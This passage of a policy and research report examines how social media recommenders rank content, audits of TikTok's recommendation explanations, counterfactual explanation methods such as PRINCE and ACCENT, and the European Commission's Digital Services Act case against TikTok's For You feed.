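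Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement. People who saw fewer of these posts liked 4.15 per cent of posts, compared with 4.96 per cent in the control group, and reposted 0.46 per cent, compared with 0.74 per cent. The experiment was too small to rule out losses of that size, which would matter to a company considering such a ranking.

A much larger test did detect changes in use, in both directions. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the same election. Some of the rankings promoted constructive posts, and one added news from reliable sources with a range of political views. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5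 points out of 100. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so at least on X the existing ranking was not maximising these users' active time.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The news ranking was among the best at reducing hostility but worsened people's experience the most, perhaps because bad news is unpleasant. So people don't necessarily prefer a feed that makes them less hostile. All these effects are small, and the extension worked only on computers, although most people use social media on their phones.

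Some designs may avoid this conflict. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

Turning off a ranking may not undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to the ranked or the chronological feed. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the ranked feed increased engagement, shifted people's policy priorities in a conservative direction and led more of them to follow conservative activists. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had little effect on their views or on whom they followed. The Twitter audit may therefore have underestimated the ranking's total effect, because earlier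 rankings had probably influenced whom its participants followed. Replayed viewing histories have the same weakness.

### What platforms gain from other signals

Companies rank by engagement because doing so brings people back. Cunningham and colleagues report, from a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, that several had kept some users on chronological feeds for long periods, and that those users spent much less time on the service. When researchers switched people to a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months.

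The workshop also concluded that other signals can keep even more people coming back, but the benefit may take a long time to appear. Facebook removed several measures of quality from some users' rankings, including those that demoted clickbait. After a month these users saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos had reduced watch time by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but Goodrow credited it with later raising watch time. Companies typically test a new feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, so they could easily reject changes whose benefits take longer to appear.

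Survey answers are harder to use than viewing data because they are so scarce. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University notes that TikTok shows one video at a time until the user swipes, so it can measure viewing time for every video. The institute knows of no platform that asks for an opinion after every item. YouTube and other companies predict the missing answers, but one platform at the workshop said that its predictions typically correlated with real answers at only about 0.2. If a company used such predictions to pick the better half of a set of posts, the average rating would rise by only about a fifth as much as if it knew every answer. Milli and colleagues used real answers to re-rank their feed, so a live version, which would have to rely on predictions, would probably differ less from Twitter's.

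The most relevant evidence for video comes from Facebook Reels. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked randomly chosen users how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. Of the videos that Meta's earlier rules had classed as true interests, only 48.3 per cent were interests according to the users. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2 per cent. Meta now uses the model's predictions to move videos modestly up or down the ranking. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. Users' stated preferences evidently contained information that the earlier signals had missed.

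Meta's choice of question matters, though. Bakhshi and colleagues tested whether answers to each of their three questions helped to predict if a user would come back the next day. Adding answers to the question about returning raised accuracy from 78 to 83 per cent, while the other two made no significant difference. In a two-week test, ranking by predicted answers to the question about returning increased sessions per user by 0.03 per cent and reduced presses of "Not interested" by 2.6 per cent.

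The fall in complaints suggests that many users were better off. But the question is about what people expect to do, not whether they approve of it. A viewer of feed B who knows they can't stay away could truthfully answer "very likely", and the system would then send them more of the same. Asking whether the video was worth their time would be more likely to reveal the problem, but that answer did not help predict who would return, so a company that ranks for return visits has little reason to use it.

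## Explanations of a single recommendation

In December 2022, TikTok introduced a panel called "Why this video", which gives viewers reasons for a recommendation (Tubefilter, 2022). Viewers open it from the share menu. According to TikTok's announcement, the possible reasons include what the person has watched, liked, shared, commented on or searched for, which accounts they follow, and what is new or popular in their region.

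### How accurate are TikTok's notes?

A journalist at dot.LA, a technology news site, spent about a week and a half reading these notes soon after the launch. Some videos had no note. For a Christmas sangria recipe, TikTok gave the reasons "you shared similar videos" and "this video is popular in your country". The first reason was plausible, because the journalist did send recipes to friends. But an ordinary user can't check such a note, because few people remember every video they have shared and nobody outside TikTok knows which ones it counts as similar.

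Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, avoided the problem of memory by using automated accounts whose full history they knew. Some accounts liked videos, shared them or followed other accounts, and others did nothing. They then compared the reasons TikTok gave for its recommendations with what each account had done and with data about the videos.

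The explanations always included some generic reasons, such as the video's popularity in the country. Many of the personal reasons contradicted the accounts' behaviour. One account had never written a comment, yet TikTok explained 34 per cent of the videos it received with "You commented on similar videos", which is false however loosely TikTok defines "similar". The share of wrong explanations for this account may be higher, because a reason can match an account's behaviour and still be wrong. For example, if an account has liked cooking videos, TikTok might give that as the reason for recommending another one when it would have recommended the video anyway because it was popular.

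The generic reasons may well be true, but they apply to millions of people, so they can't explain why one person's feed is full of sad videos and another's is not.

TikTok does not appear to have announced any change to the notes since their launch. Mosnar and colleagues repeated other TikTok audits in early 2025, but they borrowed only some measures from this audit and did not test the notes again. They found that audit results for TikTok often hold only briefly, so the 34 per cent figure may be out of date.

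In an experiment reported in *Understanding the “Why”*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) asked 120 participants to judge such notes from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X in described scenarios. Participants found the notes fairly satisfactory. Those who understood recommendation algorithms better rated them more favourably, and this mattered more than the platform or the style of explanation. Many participants still doubted that the platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work. Alam and colleagues conclude that better design is not enough and that users need to learn more about algorithms. But general knowledge of algorithms would not help a user notice a false note about their own history. Because participants were judging described scenarios, they could tell whether a note such as "You commented on similar videos" was clear, but not whether it was true.

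Platforms also have a commercial reason to explain their recommendations. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025) cites research showing that explanations increase trust and make recommendations more persuasive. A platform can get these benefits even from an incorrect explanation, as long as people believe it.

### Which videos follow from past behaviour?

Researchers can also look for reasons in a person's viewing record, without relying on TikTok's notes. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used records of 9.2 million views donated by 347 TikTok users. They labelled each video by whether it appeared to follow from the person's past behaviour.

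The researchers called a recommendation "exploit", the engineers' term for using known interests, if the video met any one of several conditions. For example, the person might already follow its creator, or might recently have liked a video with one of the same hashtags. They called the rest "explore". By this measure, TikTok used people's interests in 30 to 50 per cent of the first thousand videos it showed them.

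A matching hashtag doesn't prove that the earlier like caused the recommendation. Accidental matches also add up, because a video gets the label if it meets any one of the conditions. With ten independent conditions, each with a 5 per cent chance of matching by accident, about 40 per cent of videos would get the label (1 − 0.95¹⁰). As a check, the team compared real feeds with a randomised baseline and with five automated accounts that watched 1,000 videos each. They also inserted each video at the same point in other people's feeds and counted how often it would get the same label. If it would get that label in nearly all of them, the recommendation is hardly personalised.

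### Removing part of the history

We can test whether a user's action caused a recommendation by removing the action and checking whether the recommendation changes. This gives a counterfactual explanation, a description of what would have to be different for the system to recommend something else. In an example from *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025), a user gets *John Wick* because they liked *Taken* and *The Equalizer*. Without those two likes, they would have got *Mean Girls*.

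Suppose a viewer has watched two sad songs and three football clips. A simple recommender is choosing between two new videos, a sad one and one of great goals. It scores each by adding up its similarities to the five already watched.

| Video watched | Similarity to sad video | Similarity to goals video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sad song | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.8 |
| Second sad song | 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.7 |
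| First football clip | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Second football clip | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Third football clip | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.9 | +0.1 |

The sad video scores 2.0 and the goals video scores 1.9. If the user had not watched the second song, the goals video would win by 1.8 to 1.2, so "Because you watched this song" is a correct explanation.

Other explanations are possible. Removing the first song instead would also have changed the result, to 1.8 against 1.1, so the choice of which song to name is arbitrary. Adding one more football clip like the third would have changed it too, giving the goals video 2.5 and the sad video 2.1, so it is equally true that the sad video was recommended because the viewer hadn't watched enough football.

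All these explanations are true whether the viewer enjoys the music or is in distress, because the similarities are the same in both cases.

### PRINCE: the smallest set of actions

Removing one action is often not enough to change a recommendation, and there are too many combinations of actions to try them all. Even 30 actions can be combined in more than a billion ways. *PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2020) gives a fast way to find the smallest set of actions whose removal changes the recommendation, for one family of recommenders.

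These recommenders treat users, products, reviews and categories as points in a network. Each of the user's actions is a link from the user's point to another. A random walk starts at the user's point and follows links, with a 15 per cent chance at each step of jumping back to the start. A product's score is the share of time the walk spends there, and the system recommends the highest-scoring product that the user has not already bought, rated or reviewed.

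Removing a link changes the walker's whole route, which seems to require recalculating everything for each combination. Ghazimatin and colleagues proved that it doesn't. The score of product i after some removals is

score(i) = c × Σ w_a × s(a, i)

The sum runs over the remaining actions a. The weight w_a is the original chance that the walker leaves by that action's link. The term s(a, i) is the score of product i when the walker starts at the other end of that link and all the user's actions have been removed from the network. The factor c depends on which actions remain but is the same for every product, so it can't affect which product ranks first.

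The recommended product r therefore stays ahead of a rival j as long as

Σ w_a × (s(a, r) − s(a, j)) > 0

Each action adds a fixed amount to the lead or takes a fixed amount from it, whatever happens to the other actions. PRINCE uses this in four steps:

1. Remove all the user's actions from the network and calculate the terms s(a, i).
2. For one rival, work out how much each action adds to the recommended product's lead.
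3. Remove actions, starting with the one that adds most, until the lead is gone.
4. Repeat this for the other rivals and keep the shortest list.

Taking the largest amounts first gives the smallest possible set, because the amounts don't change as the set grows. In the song example, the amounts are the numbers in the last column if all the actions have equal weight. The method would remove the first song, and the lead would fall from 0.1 to −0.7.

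The researchers tested PRINCE on 500 users with between 10 and 100 actions, in data from Amazon and the book site Goodreads. When the rival had to come from the original top five, the explanations contained an average of 3.4 actions on Amazon and 1.7 on Goodreads. A simpler method, which removed the actions that contributed most to the recommended product's score, averaged 4.6 and 2.2. For one user's baby stroller, PRINCE's explanation was a single action, a high rating for a nursery storage unit. The simpler method's explanation had five, starting with a rating for men's hair paste. The simpler method does worse because an action that raises the recommended product's score can raise its rivals' scores just as much.

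The length of an explanation also depends on which candidates the engineers allow. On Amazon, the average fell from 5.1 actions with three candidates to 1.8 with 20, because a larger group is more likely to include a product that scores almost as high as the recommended one.

Of 500 paid online workers, 70 per cent found PRINCE's explanations, which are based on the user's own actions, more useful than ones that traced a path through other users and products. In a second test, workers imagined receiving a recommendation and rated its explanation from 1 ("not useful at all") to 3 ("completely useful"). PRINCE averaged 1.91 and the path method 1.78, a statistically significant difference, but both were below 2 ("partially useful"). Explanations with three actions scored higher (2.21) than those with one (1.87). Only 18 explanations had three actions, but the result gives some reason to doubt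 that the shortest explanation is always the best.

### ACCENT: estimating influence in neural recommenders

PRINCE's proof doesn't apply to neural recommenders such as YouTube's. In these systems, a user's action also affects recommendations through training, because each viewing moves the embeddings slightly. To remove an action's effect completely, engineers would have to retrain the model without it, which would take far too long for every action in every user's history.

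Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, estimate the result of retraining instead. Their method, ACCENT, uses influence functions, a technique from statistics. If a model has learned from n examples, the effect of leaving one out is roughly

new parameters − old parameters ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × g

The gradient g describes how the error on that example would change if the parameters moved slightly. The Hessian matrix H measures how sharply the average error on all the examples curves as the parameters move. If it curves sharply, the average error rises quickly as the parameters move away from their trained values, so leaving one example out changes them little.

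For example, suppose a model's only parameter is the rating it predicts for everybody. It has learned from the ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it predicts their average, 3. If the error is half the squared difference, then H is 1, and g for the rating of 5 is 3 − 5 = −2. The formula gives a change of −2/5 = −0.4, so the estimated prediction without that rating is 2.6. Retraining would give 2.5, the average of the other four. With thousands of ratings, the estimate for this model would be almost exact, but such estimates are less reliable for neural networks.

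For each of the user's actions, ACCENT estimates the model's parameters without that action, then calculates how the scores of the recommended item and a rival would change. The difference between these changes is the action's influence on the recommended item's lead. Much like PRINCE, it then removes the most influential actions first until the estimated lead is gone, and repeats this for every rival in the original top five, ten or 20. To save time, it assumes that removing an action changes only the embeddings of the user and the item involved, and that the influence of several actions is the sum of their separate influences. Because of these assumptions, it can't guarantee that the set of actions it finds is the smallest possible, or that removing them would actually change the recommendation.

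The researchers tested ACCENT's explanations on two neural recommenders, using film ratings from 452 people. For each person, they removed the films that ACCENT had named, retrained the model and checked whether the predicted replacement became the top recommendation. With five candidates, it did for 82 per cent of people on one recommender, with an average of 2.8 films removed, and for 57 per cent on the other, with an average of 4.7 removed. One explanation was that a person would have been recommended *Donnie Brasco* instead of *The Silence of the Lambs* if they had not watched *Contact* and *Fargo*.

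On the second recommender, more than four in ten explanations were wrong about what the person would have been recommended. The typical error in the estimated influences was 0.36, slightly larger than the standard deviation of the true influences (0.34). On the first recommender, the typical error was about a third of the corresponding standard deviation. A viewer reading one of these explanations could not tell which kind of model had produced it.

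ACCENT still did better than the alternatives. One alternative was to choose films by their attention weights, which people often treat as explanations. These are numbers inside some neural networks that determine how much each input contributes. Sets of films chosen this way changed the recommendation as predicted in 73 to 77 per cent of cases and were larger than ACCENT's.

*On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested ACCENT and related methods on films and on businesses reviewed on Yelp. The explanations were worse when the recommendations were more accurate. This is probably because much of a user's history supports an accurate recommendation, so removing a few items cannot change it.

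Adding three more sad songs to the example, each with the same similarities as the second, increases the sad video's lead from 0.1 to 2.2. Removing three songs only reduces that lead to a tie, so the smallest explanation contains four of the five. The more one subject dominates a feed, the more of the history an explanation has to include, and "because you watched this song" is then no longer true of any single song.

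### Measuring whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives actually determined the recommendation. *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Wang and Li, 2022) proposes a way to score the faithfulness of any explanation that names items from the user's history, however the system produced it. The method removes those items from the training data, retrains the model, and compares the recommended item's new score with that of the highest-scoring alternative. The further the recommended item falls behind, the more faithful the explanation.

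In the original example, naming the second sad song would score 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6. Naming the third football clip would score 1.3 − 1.9 = −0.6, because the sad video's lead would grow without that clip.

In a study with 400 people, these scores agreed with human judgements of the explanations better than conventional measures did. This suggests that faithful explanations can also be convincing, but the participants could not see inside the model, so their judgements don't show whether an explanation is faithful. All three researchers worked at ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, so people there knew how to run such a test in the year TikTok introduced its notes, but TikTok has not published one.

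Retraining takes a lot of computation, so many researchers keep the trained model and hide part of the user's history from it. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 methods this way, including PRINCE and ACCENT, on three datasets and six recommenders. Hiding a video shows what the current model would recommend to someone with a shorter history, while retraining shows what a model would recommend if it had never learned from that viewing.

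Some methods rank all of a user's actions by importance instead of naming a set. To test these methods, Nguyen and colleagues remove the actions one group at a time and count how often the recommended item stays in the list. If the ranking is good, the item drops out quickly when they remove the most important actions first, and slowly when they remove them last. In the example, the sad video loses first place as soon as the first song is removed. In the opposite order, it stays first even after all three football clips and one song are removed.

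They also looked for a single set of actions whose removal would replace every recommendation in the list. This is closer to what a distressed viewer needs to know, which is why there are so many sad videos rather than why a particular one appeared. The methods performed about as well on lists as on single items. But how well they balanced changing the result against keeping the explanation short varied greatly by method and test, so a good result on one recommender may not carry over to another.

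A phone screen has room for only a few reasons, but explanation methods are harder to compare when explanations are short. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (2025) presents SPINRec, a newer method that outperformed earlier ones when researchers removed user actions step by step. With explanations of two or three items, several methods sometimes tied. The paper's main results exclude single-item explanations because these were too unstable to separate good methods from bad ones.

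*From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) measures how long explanations get when they must push a film out of the top five, not just out of first place. ACCENT had to remove about 10 films on average, and other methods between 12 and 21. At most 7 per cent of the successful explanations contained fewer than three films.

To solve this, they had a language model summarise the list in a phrase, such as "comedy and drama films from 1990s". They measured how well each summary matched the removed films, then subtracted how well it matched the rest of the person's history. The best average match was 0.52 out of 1, and the best difference was 0.22, so even good summaries also described many films unrelated to the recommendation. One summary, "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s", matched the rest of the history better than it matched the removed films.

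When one subject dominates a feed, a summary could still be more helpful than a list. An explanation such as "Because you watched many videos about loneliness" would at least show the pattern to the viewer, or to a parent looking at the account with them.

### What a viewer's own history leaves out

Even a perfectly faithful explanation based on a viewer's own actions is incomplete. In the example, the similarity of 0.8 between the second song and the sad video depends on what other people watched, if the recommender calculates it from co-viewing. The explanation includes the song but not where the 0.8 comes from.

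Ghazimatin and colleagues left other people out of PRINCE's explanations partly to protect their privacy. If a shop explains a recommendation by saying that someone you follow bought the product, you may be able to guess who it was, especially if you follow few people. About three quarters of the workers in their survey objected to appearing in other people's explanations or wanted to be anonymous. The researchers also wanted explanations that users could act on, and users can change only their own behaviour.

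These are good reasons for leaving other viewers out of a note on a phone. But in a case like the home videos of children, leaving them out hides the cause, because "because you watched a similar video" would be true for both the grandmother and the predatory stranger.

The notes also omit the feed's objective. The Knight First Amendment Institute lists session length and return visits among the outcomes that companies tune their feeds to increase, but no such outcome is among the reasons TikTok can give. A viewer could therefore read every note in their feed without learning that a video ranked first because people find it hard to stop watching.

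Counterfactual methods could fill these gaps if they changed more than the viewer's history. Three such tests would be especially useful for finding exploitative selection, but the platform would have to run most of them itself.

### Removing a group of other viewers

A platform could remove a group of viewers from the training data, retrain the recommender and see which recommendations disappear. For children's home videos, the group might be everyone who had recently watched sexual content. In the earlier example, two home videos had 100 viewers each and shared 60, of whom 50 were strangers who had come from sexual content. Without those 50, each video would have 50 viewers, ten of them shared, and the similarity would fall from 0.6 to 0.2. If the shared viewers were relatives and classmates, removing everyone who had recently watched sexual content would exclude hardly any of them, and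 the similarity would stay close to 0.6.

This test is only a proposal made in this report. The closest published method, in *Explaining Group Recommendations via Counterfactuals* (2026), is for people who receive recommendations together, such as friends choosing a film. It searches their combined history for items whose removal would make a recommendation disappear. That explains a recommendation to the group, whereas the proposed test measures how one group's viewing affects what everyone else sees.

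The test could take less computation with influence estimates, but Tran and colleagues designed theirs for removing a handful of actions and warn that they get less accurate as more are removed. Removing thousands of viewers would probably require retraining the model, perhaps on a sample of the data. The platform would also have to choose the group in advance, from viewing histories that have the gaps described earlier.

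Privacy is less of an obstacle here than in a personal note because the result is a statistic about a large group. It should still go to an auditor or regulator, not to viewers, because telling a predator which audience a video attracts could help them find more such videos.

### Replacing watch time with satisfaction

The second test keeps the viewer's history the same and changes the objective. Adding a satisfaction term to the objective can reverse the order of two videos, as in the earlier ranking example. If it reversed the order of the sad video and the goals video, the platform could truthfully tell the viewer that the sad video came first because the platform ranks by watch time.

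As far as published work shows, telling an individual viewer which recommendations depend on the objective is still only a proposal, though parts of it have been tried. In the Twitter audit, researchers rebuilt each person's feed from that person's own answers, and Meta used predictions from surveys to adjust the ranking of Facebook Reels. Both reported their results as averages.

The test also has the weakness of surveys, which miss people who don't respond. Social Media Today's *Meta’s Outlines How It’s Improved Its Reels Recommendations* quotes Meta as saying that it weights survey answers to correct for this. But if people in distress differ from respondents in ways that Meta can't observe, weighting can't recover what they would have said. The recommender might then predict their satisfaction with sad videos from the answers of people who simply like sad songs.

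Neither surveys nor a change of objective can reveal harm to people other than the viewer, so a case like the home videos of children would need the first test.

### Switching a safeguard on and off

A platform could run its recommender on the same viewer's history with and without a safeguard. The difference between the two lists of recommendations would show what the safeguard changes for that viewer.

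Parts of this proposal also have precedents. TikTok's randomised test of its safeguard allows a comparison of averages across users. Outside researchers have compared automated accounts with identical histories, but they varied the accounts' behaviour because they can't choose which version of the software serves an account. Platforms can choose the version, so the proposal is for them to compare one real viewer's feed with and without a safeguard.

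The comparison is exact only for the next batch of videos. After that, the two lists would lead to different viewing, and nobody knows how the person would have responded to videos they never saw. Engineers could extend the comparison by simulating a viewer who watches each type of video for as long as the real person usually did. The result would then depend on the assumption that these habits stay the same, but they might change if the person's mood improved.

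Even the first batch could be informative. If 70 of the next 100 videos were sad without the safeguard and 25 were sad with it, the platform would have direct evidence that the mix depended on its choice of software and not just on the viewer's history. TikTok was running both versions in early 2022, so it could have made this comparison for Chase Nasca's account while he was still using it.

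## The European Commission's case against TikTok's For You feed

No law mentions that comparison, but the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to look for and reduce harm that their recommenders may cause. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced its preliminary view that TikTok had done neither properly. The Commission's core complaint, set out in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, is that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image.

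Officials called the Commission's action against TikTok the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommender, and said they knew of no similar action elsewhere (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). Three months earlier, the New Mexico judge in Meta's case had refused to order changes to the design of the company's algorithms.

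### What the law requires of a recommender

The Act's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok has 169 million, according to Solarova (2026). Article 34 requires these services to assess the risks they create, including foreseeable harm to people's mental well-being, and to consider how their recommenders contribute to them. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective means. According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the Commission thinks TikTok broke both articles.

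Because these duties concern foreseeable risks, the Commission has to show that TikTok could have seen the danger and did too little to examine or reduce it. It doesn't have to prove that the feed made any particular person ill, so its task is much easier than that of Chase Nasca's parents in a wrongful death case.

The Act has other rules on recommenders, which the November finding does not directly concern. A platform must state in its terms, in plain language, the main parameters that determine what it recommends and why some count for more than others. If viewing time outweighs pressing "Not interested", users should be able to read that in the terms. But a general list of parameters wouldn't tell users why particular videos appeared in their own feed.

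The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of the feed that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. A distressed user may never look for this option, but it gives an auditor a baseline. If 8 of 100 videos in the unprofiled feed are sad, compared with 60 of 100 in the same person's usual feed, the general popularity of sad videos could explain 8 of those 60 but not the other 52.

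Finally, platforms must give approved researchers access to data for studying these risks. The Commission's investigation of TikTok, which it opened in February 2024, also covers this duty, according to Verdict's *EU preliminary findings note TikTok breached DSA*.

### Why the investigators chose permitted videos

Officials said they had deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, which one official called the "least harmful" category. Their examples included "what I eat in a day" videos and "SkinnyTok", a trend about being thin. They argued that one such video may do no damage, but that hundreds or thousands in a row can harm people's mental well-being.

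Because the investigators relied on permitted videos, the argument has to be about how many of them the recommender serves to one person, and how close together. If they had relied on prohibited videos, TikTok could have replied that its moderators had missed some and promised to delete them. Most of the distressing videos in Nasca's feed were also permitted.

It is harder to show that repetition causes harm. The Commission, quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, says that repeated exposure "may" increase sadness or anxiety, lower self-esteem, or worsen existing eating disorders. The warning is sensible, but people who receive hundreds of videos about dieting probably differed from other users before they received the first one.

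A fair test would take people whose feeds are already full of such videos and, for a randomly chosen half of these people, spread the videos out over time. If one group saw 300 videos in three days and the other saw the same 300 over a month, a difference in mood would be due to the repetition rather than the content of any single video. TikTok's randomised safeguard test came close to this design.

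### What the evidence can support

The investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. The documents may matter most because, according to the Commission, TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments but failed to analyse them properly or set suitable safeguards. If that is right, TikTok would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen those problems.

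Officials said their tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This is reasonable for the central claim, because tests with automated accounts can show how the feed responds to watching. They can also show whether watching outweighs pressing "Not interested", if an account presses the button and keeps watching. But they can't show that a redesigned recommender would work better, because only TikTok can run one on its service.

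Nasca's account received about 540 videos a day, so a single feed like it would supply 20,000 videos in 37 days. The number of feeds matters more than the number of videos. If the 20,000 videos came from 20 accounts with 1,000 each, and ten of the feeds narrowed, the estimated rate of narrowing would be 50 per cent, plus or minus about 22 percentage points. A small number of feeds would still be enough to show that narrowing can happen, which may be all that the duty to assess risks requires.

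Outsiders can't tell how many feeds there were, because the Commission is keeping its specific test methods secret. It says platforms could otherwise game them. The worry is realistic, since TikTok bans accounts that it recognises as automated, and a company that could recognise the Commission's accounts could show them a better feed. TikTok still has the right to examine the evidence and challenge it.

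Everyone else has to take the Commission's results on trust, though, which is a weakness in a case that could affect every platform with a similar feed. Academic audits of TikTok have reached different answers depending on how they measured a feed, so the Commission's definition of "similar content" matters. The Commission could publish its methods once it stops using them. Independent researchers could also repeat the main tests with TikTok's data, if the company meets its duty to provide access.

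### Why TikTok's controls did not satisfy the Commission

TikTok tries to break up repetitive feeds with a technique it calls dispersion. The Commission considers it ineffective because users still see similar videos too often. For example, a hypothetical rule against placing two sad videos next to each other would still allow every second video to be sad, which at Nasca's rate would be 270 a day. Limits on each subject could fail in a similar way. If loneliness, break-ups, dieting and self-criticism were each limited to 15 per cent of a feed, videos about feeling bad could still make up 60 per cent of it.

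Users can also refresh the feed, but the Commission found that this helps only briefly. New York makes a similar allegation about TikTok's reset tool in its complaint. If both are right, anyone who resets the feed to avoid a subject will have to keep resetting it.

The finding on the "Not interested" button matters most for judging whether the recommender serves the viewer. Officials said that the button stops working after a while. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission found that this happens because the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than a user's express choice to see less of something. Suppose one press subtracts 10 points from a subject's score, and each similar video that the user watches to the end adds one. Ten more videos would cancel the press, possibly within a few minutes. In academic tests with automated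 accounts, unwanted subjects could also come back once an account started watching them again.

Some people who press the button and then watch ten more videos will have changed their minds, as TikTok could argue. But if the recommender treats every later viewing as a withdrawal of the complaint, the users who find a subject hardest to resist will be the least able to remove it from their feeds.

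### Ranking without viewing time

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would go much further than improving the controls, because TikTok gets this signal from every video it shows.

A feed could still narrow if it stopped using viewing time. In the earlier example of a sad feed, the mix of videos in each new batch matched each kind's share of watch time in the last one. Suppose the mix instead matched each kind's share of likes, and the viewer liked one in 10 sad videos and one in 20 of the rest.

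| Batch | Sad videos in 100, ranked by viewing time | Sad videos in 100, ranked by likes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 25 | 18 |
| 3 | 50 | 31 |
| 4 | 75 | 47 |
| 5 | 90 | 64 |

The feed still narrows, though more slowly, because any signal that favours one subject will narrow it if the system keeps feeding that signal back into its recommendations. The Commission counts both liking and watching as engagement signals. If TikTok stopped using viewing time and relied more on likes, it might satisfy the narrowest reading of the remedy without solving the problem.

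It is also hard to say whether a search counts as a stated preference. TikTok's staff reportedly thought that song searches had probably triggered Nasca's feed. If so, a system that treated searches as stated preferences might have produced a feed that started the same way.

Some users state no preferences at all. Most of the Kuaishou users in the study of unwanted videos flagged nothing for a month. TikTok could show such people popular videos and videos from accounts they follow, which would make the feed safer for some but duller for many. Or it could predict what they would say if asked, as YouTube and Meta already do with their surveys. But a model that makes these predictions will probably need data on what people watch and for how long. Viewing time would then be an input again, and a regulator would have to decide whether to allow that.

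Commenting on the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy, asked the Commission to explain how platforms can best use predictions of explicit preferences. It also proposed that recommenders should aim at long-term value, meaning what users want when they think ahead. Under that proposal, platforms might still use viewing time as evidence of what users want, as long as they didn't aim to increase it. This seems a better principle than banning one signal, but it would be much harder to enforce, because an inspector can more easily check whether a system uses viewing time than whether it provides long-term value.

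Experiments on other platforms suggest that ranking by stated preferences is workable and can reduce anger, though it may also hide opposing views. None tested a short-video feed that ignored viewing time altogether.

Repetition can be helpful too. A girl recovering from an eating disorder may want to hear from others in recovery every day, and a safeguard against clusters of similar videos could take those videos away. FPF's *Personalization and Youth Online* (2026), a report from a privacy think tank, concludes that no single measure deals with all the risks of personalisation and that each brings trade-offs. The risk of losing helpful videos is a strong objection to fixed limits on a subject, but a weaker one to ranking by stated preferences, because the girl could ask for recovery videos and keep getting them. Ranking by stated preferences is harder to defend when somebody in the middle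 of the illness asks for videos about extreme dieting.

### The EU KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026, the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act (Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy), a separate law that would include much of this remedy for people under 18. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired the Act's rule on recommenders.

That rule is in Article 10. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, it would require recommenders not to exploit a minor's vulnerability or attention, and platforms would have to evaluate them by quality, safety and mental-health outcomes. It would impose four specific duties:

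- Give explicitly stated preferences priority and the most weight.
- Switch off, by default, recommendations that depend on implicit signals of a minor's engagement.
- Do not rely on personal data from outside the service.
- Do not expose minors to suggested content that endangers their privacy, safety or security, including where the danger comes from meeting it repeatedly.

Martin describes the proposal more mildly, as a ban on relying "solely" on engagement signals. A platform that combined viewing time with an occasional survey would comply with such a ban, but not with a rule that switches implicit signals off by default.

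The last duty is the closest to the TikTok case, because it covers repetition that may be dangerous even if each video is acceptable. It could also conflict with the first duty. If a 16-year-old explicitly asks for weight-loss videos, a platform would have to prioritise that request without showing so many that they became harmful. The proposal would have to let safety limit such requests, because otherwise the most vulnerable users could ask for the feed it is supposed to prevent.

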